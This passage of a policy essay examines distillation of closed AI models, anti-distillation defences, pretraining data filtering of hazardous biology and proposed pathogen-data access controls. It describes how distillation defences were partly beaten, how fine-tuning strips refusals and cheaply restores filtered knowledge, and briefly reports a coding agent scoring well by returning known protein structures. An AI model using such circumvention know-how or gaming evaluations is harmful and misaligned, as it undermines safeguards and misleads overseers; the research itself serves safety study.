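The developer starts with a pre-trained model, usually an open-weight one, and needs prompts for the teacher. According to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a typical dataset has about a million prompts, and finding good ones is often the hardest part. A model can also help write prompts. Gudibande's team took ten factual questions with answers from an existing test and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them.

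The teacher then answers the prompts, ideally with its reasoning written out, which researchers call a trace. The developer removes duplicates and garbled text, and can discard traces that reach a wrong answer when the correct one is known. The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student trains on the remaining answers in the same way as in pre-training.

Lambert describes training on a teacher model's outputs as the start of a long process. The developer then has the student write its own answers, trains it again on the best ones, and finishes with extensive reinforcement learning. A teacher can still write the tasks or grade the attempts at this stage, but the student has to make the attempts.

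A project may need only a few thousand answers from a closed model. In an early Chinese example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes their paper among more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

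### What students learned in experiments

Gudibande and colleagues trained three open models to imitate ChatGPT: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, so it was free.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and training on more imitation data didn't help.

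The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the copy trained on the most data. ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time when it answered the same questions again. That copy also sounded authoritative in 98% of its answers. Gudibande and colleagues show a copy's answer about a machine-learning method that has the same layout as ChatGPT's but is completely wrong.

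Copying a narrow skill worked much better than copying general conversation. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations lowered LLaMA's score to 15, but training on the 6,000 factual questions raised it to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

Gudibande's team concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training and that a little fine-tuning mainly helps it use that knowledge. Starting from a better model therefore helped much more than adding imitation data. More importantly for premise 3, they also concluded that if two groups have equally good base models (models that have only been pre-trained), one can easily copy the other's behaviour without paying people to write examples. This makes a company vulnerable if its only advantage is its fine-tuning data.

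By 2025, open models were much better, and some of the models worth copying wrote out long reasoning. *s1* (2025) describes a student model trained on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. It scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 26.7% for the model it was trained from, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Some of the gain came from a program that added the word "Wait" during the test when the model was about to end its reasoning, which made it continue.

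DeepSeek did the same thing on a larger scale in January 2025, training several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own reasoning model, R1. Other open projects trained models on outputs from R1 or Alibaba's QwQ.

These results are consistent with Gudibande's. A model can't learn much mathematics from a thousand examples, so Qwen must have learned most of it already, and the examples showed it how to work through a long problem. Contest mathematics is also a narrow skill, and imitation had worked for narrow skills in 2023.

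Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on about 5,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K and about 5,000 harder contest problems from MATH. One version of this student model got only the questions and final answers, while others got reasoning traces from a commercial model.

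| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Nearly all of the improvement on GSM8K came from the reasoning traces. They train the student model to reach the answer in small steps, instead of outputting the number immediately as it does when trained only on final answers. Some of the gain may come simply from learning to write the steps out. On MATH, traces added only one to five percentage points over final answers.

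The student model probably limited the results on MATH. In their main experiments, Allouah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter distilled model from DeepSeek as the teacher. It solved 62% of the MATH problems, but its student solved only about 15%. On GSM8K, its student reached about 57%, slightly more than the students of the commercial models. A small model can therefore learn a fairly easy skill from almost any competent teacher, but a better teacher doesn't make it good at hard problems.

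### Selling answers without giving away the training data

Developers know that reasoning traces are valuable, and several now hide them or show customers only a short summary. Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learned something from the summaries, though less than from full traces.

A developer can also change the text itself. The defence that Allouah's team proposes combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a small stand-in for the student:

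$$p_{\text{released}}(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\gamma}\; p_S(v)^{\gamma}$$

A larger $\gamma$ steers the text away from tokens that are likely under the teacher but not under the small model, because the student can learn the most from them. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87% to 82%, and the student's from 57% to 39%. An earlier method, antidistillation sampling, limited the student's accuracy to 34%, with a similar drop in the teacher's.

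Both defences were much weaker against a student that gave more weight to the most useful examples. It reached 49% against the first and 52% against the second. The defences also made the teacher take 1.6 and 2.9 times as long to write its answers. Another team reported that rewriting the traces cut a student's accuracy to 8.6%, but in its published data the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, which would be of little use to customers who want to check the reasoning. Students learn from the same explanations that help customers, so a developer can't remove much of what helps a student without losing some of what helps a customer.

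### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis and operating a computer. DeepSeek's 150,000 covered reasoning, grading answers against a list of criteria, and replacing politically sensitive answers with ones Chinese censors would accept.

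Labs otherwise teach most of these skills with RL environments and hired experts. Anthropic says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Lambert estimated the amount of data by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a tenfold increase would be reasonable, so this much data could meaningfully improve a model. He called DeepSeek's share negligible.

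Anthropic's later figures are much larger. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba in a June letter reported by The Standard. By September it had raised the count to more than 151 million for May to July, according to ThePrint. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together. Anthropic had by then accused seven Chinese labs, CyberScoop reports. The table applies Lambert's assumption to all four companies with a published count.

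| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5–4 trillion |

If Alibaba's exchanges were that long, they would contain at least five times as many tokens as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But nobody outside these companies knows how long the exchanges were or how many ended up in a training set. Developers often use many tokens to produce a few good ones, for example by having a model clean up existing text. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, a US think tank that is very concerned about distillation, also warns that outsiders haven't verified the counts.

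US agencies went further than Anthropic. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the AI strategies of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They say these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

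The complaint about the $5.6 million is fair, and the figure also leaves out DeepSeek's experiments. The claim about the core of their strategy is harder to accept on this evidence. Billions of tokens across six companies is modest if Olmo 3 alone used 20 billion for one stage of training. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 is also puzzling, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have used their answers only to train later versions.

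### The Chinese side and the Kimi K3 dispute

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the agency that wrote the story. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

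The most specific public argument concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts also complained of a lack of evidence and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

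Xian's reply rules out Fable 5 as the source of most of K3's ability, but not some late fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers, and the September advisory repeats the accusation. Two weeks is very little time, though, to collect data, train on it, run more reinforcement learning and test the result. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. The dates don't show whether Moonshot used older versions of Claude.

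Reuters reviewed Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The review is useful because it doesn't depend on the American companies' counts. Alibaba researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it before training smaller Qwen models. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but did not tell companies to distil American models.

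The review shows that distillation is common in China, but it can't establish how much distillation has contributed to the progress of China's best models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

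On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP shows the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The advisory says the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period it covers, and the lead grew again during that period. Many other things changed over those two years, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that distillation was the main cause of the narrowing.

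### Why reinforcement learning limits the benefit

Lambert doubts the American account mainly because supervised fine-tuning now contributes less to a finished model. In reinforcement learning, another model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. When labs used little reinforcement learning, a good set of copied answers accounted for more of the final result.

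He also argues that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open project that builds reasoning datasets, had trouble switching to stronger teachers and often got better results from a smaller one. Researchers don't fully understand why some teachers make a student worse. If open-weight models work as well as closed ones as teachers, a developer has less need for Claude or GPT.

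Beren, a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, makes a similar case. He thinks copied traces mostly give reinforcement learning a better starting point, by helping a model reach its first successes on tasks it would otherwise always fail. But DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly. A developer without a teacher model can also let its own model try each task many times and train it on its successful attempts.

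The advisory lists reinforcement learning among the skills that Chinese companies distilled, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Lambert accepts that this happened but considers the numbers too small to matter much. But he made his estimate in February, before the much larger count for Alibaba, and even he expects distillation to help a lot when a model enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

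### What distillation replaces

Distillation mainly replaces examples that people write or grade. Beren says that companies like his prefer models to human experts because models are vastly cheaper and give much of the same quality. In his newsletter Interconnected, the investor Kevin Xu describes distillation as a fix for a shortage of data. After visiting most of China's leading labs, he reported that the country had no full-fledged equivalent of Scale AI or Mercor, and that one team had tried local vendors and found their work poor. He thought this mattered most to independent labs, because labs inside large technology companies had their own user data. The later count for Alibaba makes that distinction look less clear.

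Distillation can also save some of the cost of RL environments, because a teacher can write thousands of tasks, though someone still has to make sure the student can't cheat on them. It saves some exploration too, because good traces show what successful reasoning looks like, but they don't contain the teacher's design, settings or data mixture.

Training on a closed model's outputs does not remove the cost of pre-training a base model. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the $6ND$ rule gives about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or nearly $8 million at the October 2026 rental price and 35% utilisation. By the same rule, training it further on 1,000 traces takes only about $10^{19}$ FLOP, or roughly $20, even with 10,000 tokens in each trace and five passes over the data. The s1 project was cheap because Alibaba had already paid for pre-training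 and published the weights.

An outsider who wants to match a frontier model therefore needs a base model of nearly the same quality, plus enough chips for reinforcement learning. If nobody has published such a base model, a large collection of the teacher's answers won't make up for the lack of one. So distillation weakens premise 3 considerably but leaves premise 2 mostly intact. Distillation is most useful to companies that already have a strong model and many chips, and to small groups that want one narrow skill. The second case is worrying because a small group may need only one skill to do harm.

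Distillation may also remove the original lab's safeguards. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. Gudibande's team found that training LLaMA on ChatGPT's outputs made it less likely to write toxic text, because those outputs included refusals. But a developer who wants a model without safeguards can leave the refusals out of the training data.

### What full withholding can still prevent

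To distil a model, outsiders need to be able to query it, or at least to have a collection of its answers. A lab that keeps a model entirely to itself provides neither. Outsiders can still distil the weaker models the lab sells, but they can't copy a skill that only the unreleased model has. Giving a few trusted customers early access exposes some of the model's answers, but far fewer than a public release would.

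The protection ends quickly once a company starts selling access, as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests. Closing access later doesn't recover the answers people have already saved. Gudibande's team built its dataset from tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations on public websites, without sending those prompts to OpenAI.

Keeping a model off the market is also expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access. Interconnects notes that Anthropic could offer its latest models only inside its own products, but doubts that any leading lab will stop selling API access soon. If one did, Xu expects that Chinese labs that rely on distillation would suffer a temporary setback. They would have to buy or build the data instead, and he thinks a domestic data industry would grow to meet the demand, since such an industry needs little technology that China lacks.

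## Leaving hazardous data out of open models

A developer that withholds a whole model gives up the income from selling it and the work that other researchers could do with it. Some developers instead publish the code and weights but leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone can then run the model, but it should contain little knowledge of, for example, the viruses that infect people. This deliberate barrier works only if outsiders can't cheaply restore the missing data.

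Developers usually make models safer after pre-training, by teaching them to refuse dangerous requests or adding a program that screens questions and answers. Neither method protects an open-weight model well. Anyone with the weights can run them without the screening program, and a little further training usually removes the refusals, because the knowledge is still in the weights. If developers leave the dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to train the model on it.

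Developers of general models can filter hazardous documents out of a large text collection. Those documents usually stay on the public web, so filtering protects only the filtered model. People who hold specialised laboratory measurements can instead decide who may use them, which affects every model that might be trained later.

### Filtering a language model's training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Each model took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, or roughly $50,000 at the October 2026 rental price and 35% utilisation. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

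They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They used a language model to compile a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the same subjects. A simple text search then cleared every document with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92% of the pre-training documents. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could screen the rest for documents to drop.

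The classifier used less than 1% of the model's training compute. The filtering job took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $7,900 to rent, so filtering is cheap even counting the chips' idle time.

For pre-training, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the final training stage, where it cut the share of dropped documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones did not get less training.

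A model can score 46% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but an existing method for suppressing knowledge after training lowered scores further. They found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

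The researchers then trained the models further on text about the removed subjects. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the method that suppresses knowledge after training.

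This obstacle is small in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of that length costs about $50 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

They put more hope in the cost of the data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, about 4,000 times as much as the chip time, and genuinely hazardous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. On this view, premise 3 also applies to filtering, which protects a model only to the extent that the missing data is expensive to replace. But nobody knows how good an attacker's dataset has to be, and a much cheaper one might be enough.

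Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and left its useful abilities intact. The two teams used different filters and tests, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a careful filter may leave a lot of hazardous knowledge behind, because much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is ordinary chemistry and biology. Removing all of that would make the model far less useful to scientists.

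Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open model that learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from organisms of every kind. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals) but kept those that infect bacteria. NVIDIA, which helped to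 develop Evo 2, lists the same exclusion for the earlier model, Evo.

The exclusion worked as intended on the published model. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a journal commentary, notes that Evo 2 became worse at modelling the DNA of human viruses and at making predictions about them. But *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on a modest amount of the excluded kind of data restored part of the ability.

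An outsider who downloads Evo 2 gets nearly everything its developers paid for and has to add only the data they left out. Training the larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, would cost nearly $5 million by the $6ND$ rule at the October 2026 rental price. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the weights are open and the data is public, leaving data out slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

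Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2, so it is unclear how much ability the model lost to filtering or how much of it was later recovered. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison using protein models, which are cheaper to train. They used ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a protein's sequence. They trained versions with and without viral proteins in the training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

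Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
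| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of it on other proteins.

Restoring the lost performance cost under $80 in chip time even for the largest model, or about 0.4% of the compute used to train it. The price rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The $80 excludes the cost of finding suitable data, an omission they considered reasonable because most of the data is public.

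AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. This is a poor justification for a small biological model when anyone can download the data that was filtered out.

### Controlling the measurements themselves

If the removed data is already public, a more careful filter won't help much. Several proposals published in 2026 would instead control access to the most dangerous data before it becomes public.

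One reason to control data is that code is now easy to replace (premise 1). In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the original training data for three biological tools, but no internet access. The agents had 12 hours on one modest chip and either the tool's full paper or just its abstract. Given only the abstract, Claude Opus 5 matched ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool for designing protein sequences, on the chosen measure. All four agents came within about 2% of the score of an unnamed molecular design tool whose code has never been public. The average attempt cost $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

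None of the agents clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores only by returning known protein structures instead of generating new ones. The agents may also have memorized ProteinMPNN's published code, and the test for the unnamed tool was so easy that every agent scored near the maximum. Still, the results suggest that withholding code does little to stop an outsider who has the data from reproducing a simple tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not test the agents without the data.

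*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, which sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
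| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for people whose identity has been verified |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Measurements of variants more dangerous than the known natural ones, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

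The secure environments would work like OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers in England study health records without taking copies. Scientists send their code to the data, and only checked results come out. If someone trained a model there on the most hazardous data, the weights would have to stay inside too.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would cover only newly created data and apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal.

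Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. The abstract of a related *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), describes what they endorsed as a more general appeal to prevent misuse, so they may not support every detail of the five levels.

Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence that narrow controls could work. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the model got worse mainly on those families, and it could not easily infer the missing information from related viruses. Two of the researchers, Maiwald and Crook, also helped write the five-level proposal, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

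Other proposals would control different things. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would restrict finished tools according to their risk. It also proposes that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow the rules. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes managed access to a wider range of American data, including data on people, crops and livestock. He aims partly to make scattered datasets easier to combine, so managed access could help some researchers as well as restrict others.

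### Objections from open science

Open data lets scientists check each other's work and build on it without asking permission. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, and they cite the US National Institutes of Health as an example of how controls can go wrong. Its committees decide who may see people's genetic data. Decisions can take months, some scientists find them arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Deadlines and an appeals body are meant to prevent these problems, but they would work only with enough expert staff.

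*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author who admires the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, examines how it would have worked early in that outbreak. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But someone has to decide when an outbreak is significant, and fast sharing is most useful before that is obvious. The exemption would also come too late for research that scientists would otherwise have done on related viruses in the years before the outbreak.

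Secure environments are expensive, especially if researchers need to train large models inside them. Bloomfield and colleagues want a publicly funded shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Even then, a rule that keeps weights inside the environment would prevent open-weight releases of some models, and outsiders could not examine those models freely. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that inaccessible datasets make it hard for outsiders to judge what a model might be able to do.

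However, controls on hazardous data could make filtered models less risky to publish, because the data needed to restore a dangerous ability would be harder to get. That benefit depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since people could otherwise download the data from a country without them.

Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, favours graded access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. She says it is still unclear whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough or whether controls would have to cover biology more broadly. Broader controls would affect many more scientists with no connection to dangerous work.

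### When missing data is a real barrier

Leaving data out of a model is a weak barrier when the data is public, particularly if a small amount is enough to restore the missing capability. An attacker can then undo the filtering with a few dozen dollars of computing and some time and skill. The first restricted level in Bloomfield's proposal has the same weakness, since sequences of many known viruses are already public and the rules would not apply to them.

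Laboratory measurements are a stronger barrier, because coding agents and rented chips can't replace a laboratory. This barrier would weaken if models learned to predict how a virus behaves from its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict some properties of viruses this way, and say their levels would need revision if the approach became good enough.

A language model can also use facts that it never learned, if the user puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The models did much worse when the researchers added the method that suppresses knowledge after training. However, no defence worked when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied text in the prompt. An agent that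 can search the web may find such text without the user's help.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single fact, but a capable model could combine many papers and explain them to someone who could not understand them without help. The models in the study were too weak to test this.

A filtered model can still use text supplied to it, which can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could offer everyone a model trained on filtered data, and let the model retrieve the missing knowledge from a separate database only for approved scientists.

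## How much protection withholding gives, and for how long

Premise 4 is that withholding protects a result in proportion to what its compute and data cost. Some earlier cases don't fit this well. Volunteers who couldn't afford a large training run found sponsors, and laboratory measurements can be cheap to make but almost impossible for an outsider to repeat. The premise is easier to test if we separate how long withholding delays people from how much harm they would otherwise do in that time.

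### Delay, harm and lost benefits

Suppose a lab withholds a model. For each group $i$ that might misuse it, let $T_i$ be the number of months before that group gets an equivalent model anyway, and $h_i$ the harm it would do each month with one. The protective value of withholding is the total harm prevented across all the groups. Withholding also has a cost, because honest users go without the model. If $B$ is the benefit they lose, then

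$$\text{net benefit of withholding} = \sum_i T_i h_i - B$$

The delay $T_i$ depends on the group's quickest route to the model. Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3. Distilling a model can be much faster once a lab sells access to it, and a leak can be faster still. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). A group might also discover the same idea independently, steal the weights, or wait for someone else to publish a similar model.

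Expensive compute and data mainly slow replication. They may also delay a rival's release, since the rival has to pay for training too, but they don't prevent theft. If the weights of a $200 million model leak after a week, withholding them protected the model for only a week.

### Three results at different prices

The table shows who could afford to replicate three hypothetical withheld results, which would cost $1,000, $1 million and $200 million, and how many H100 chips each amount would rent at the October 2026 price. It assumes that an individual can spend a few thousand dollars, a criminal group a few hundred thousand, a funded start-up $20 million and a hostile state billions.

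| Replication cost | What it rents | Individual | Criminal group | Start-up | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | One H100 for two weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 million | 170 H100s for 90 days | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| $200 million | 34,000 H100s for 90 days | No | No | No | Yes |

The middle row is the least certain. A rich criminal group might have a million dollars, but it would also need experienced engineers and a way to rent 170 chips without attracting attention. A start-up with little experience might need far more than $1 million. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 on a compute budget of about $2 million.

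To calculate protective value from this, suppose that with the model, individuals would together do $1 million of harm a month, criminal groups $4 million, the state $5 million and the start-up none. Anyone who can pay replicates the $1,000 result in one month and the other two results in three months. Everyone else waits a year, until a large company publishes something equivalent. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.

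Withholding the $1,000 result then prevents one month of harm by everyone ($10 million). Withholding the $1 million result prevents a year of harm by individuals and criminals ($60 million) and three months of harm by the state ($15 million), or $75 million in total. The total for the $200 million result is the same, because the higher price excludes only the start-up, which would do no harm.

But if the start-up published its copy, as the Brown students did with OpenGPT-2, everyone would have the $1 million result after three months.

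| Replication cost | Harm prevented if the start-up keeps its copy private | Harm prevented if it publishes its copy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $75 million | $30 million |
| $200 million | $75 million | $75 million |

Protection tends to rise with cost, but not in proportion. Making the result 1,000 times as expensive multiplies the protective value by 3 to 7.5, and a further 200-fold increase in cost either adds nothing or multiplies it by another 2.5. The gain depends on whether the higher price excludes someone who would do harm or someone who would publish. The example probably understates the effect of cost a little, because it assumes that a large company publishes after a year in both of the expensive cases. Fewer companies could afford to replicate the $200 million result, so it might well take longer for one to publish it.

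Whether to withhold also depends on how much honest users lose by waiting. If they lose $3 million a month, a year's wait costs them $36 million, and withholding the $200 million result is still worth $39 million. If they lose more than $6.25 million a month, the lab should publish. A lab can reduce this loss by selling access while keeping the weights private, although that exposes the model to distillation.

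### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In the example, publication only helps attackers. In practice, publication can also help people trying to stop them, and Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for comparing the two effects.

How much attackers gain from published research depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and on whether they can use it. They may not read or understand the research, or they may need much more money and know-how to apply it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the result but not to produce it.

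Each part of a publication helps a different group of people. A new idea is most useful to strong researchers who had nearly found it themselves. Code is most useful to weaker programmers, since strong ones can rewrite it from the paper. Coding agents have presumably made the group that needs published code much smaller since 2020. Weights are most useful to people who can't pay for training, and there are more of these people when training is more expensive. This is the best theoretical support for premise 4.

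Withholding weights can block a wide range of actors who could afford to run a model but not to train it, because running a model costs so much less. Cottier estimated that using BLOOM, an open model the size of GPT-3, to write as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 for compute and $250,000 for labour. A criminal group that could never have trained BLOOM might be able to afford that.

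Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, it leads more people to work on a solution, and a good solution exists and is cheap to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Other fields meet them less often. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better defenses against nuclear weapons.

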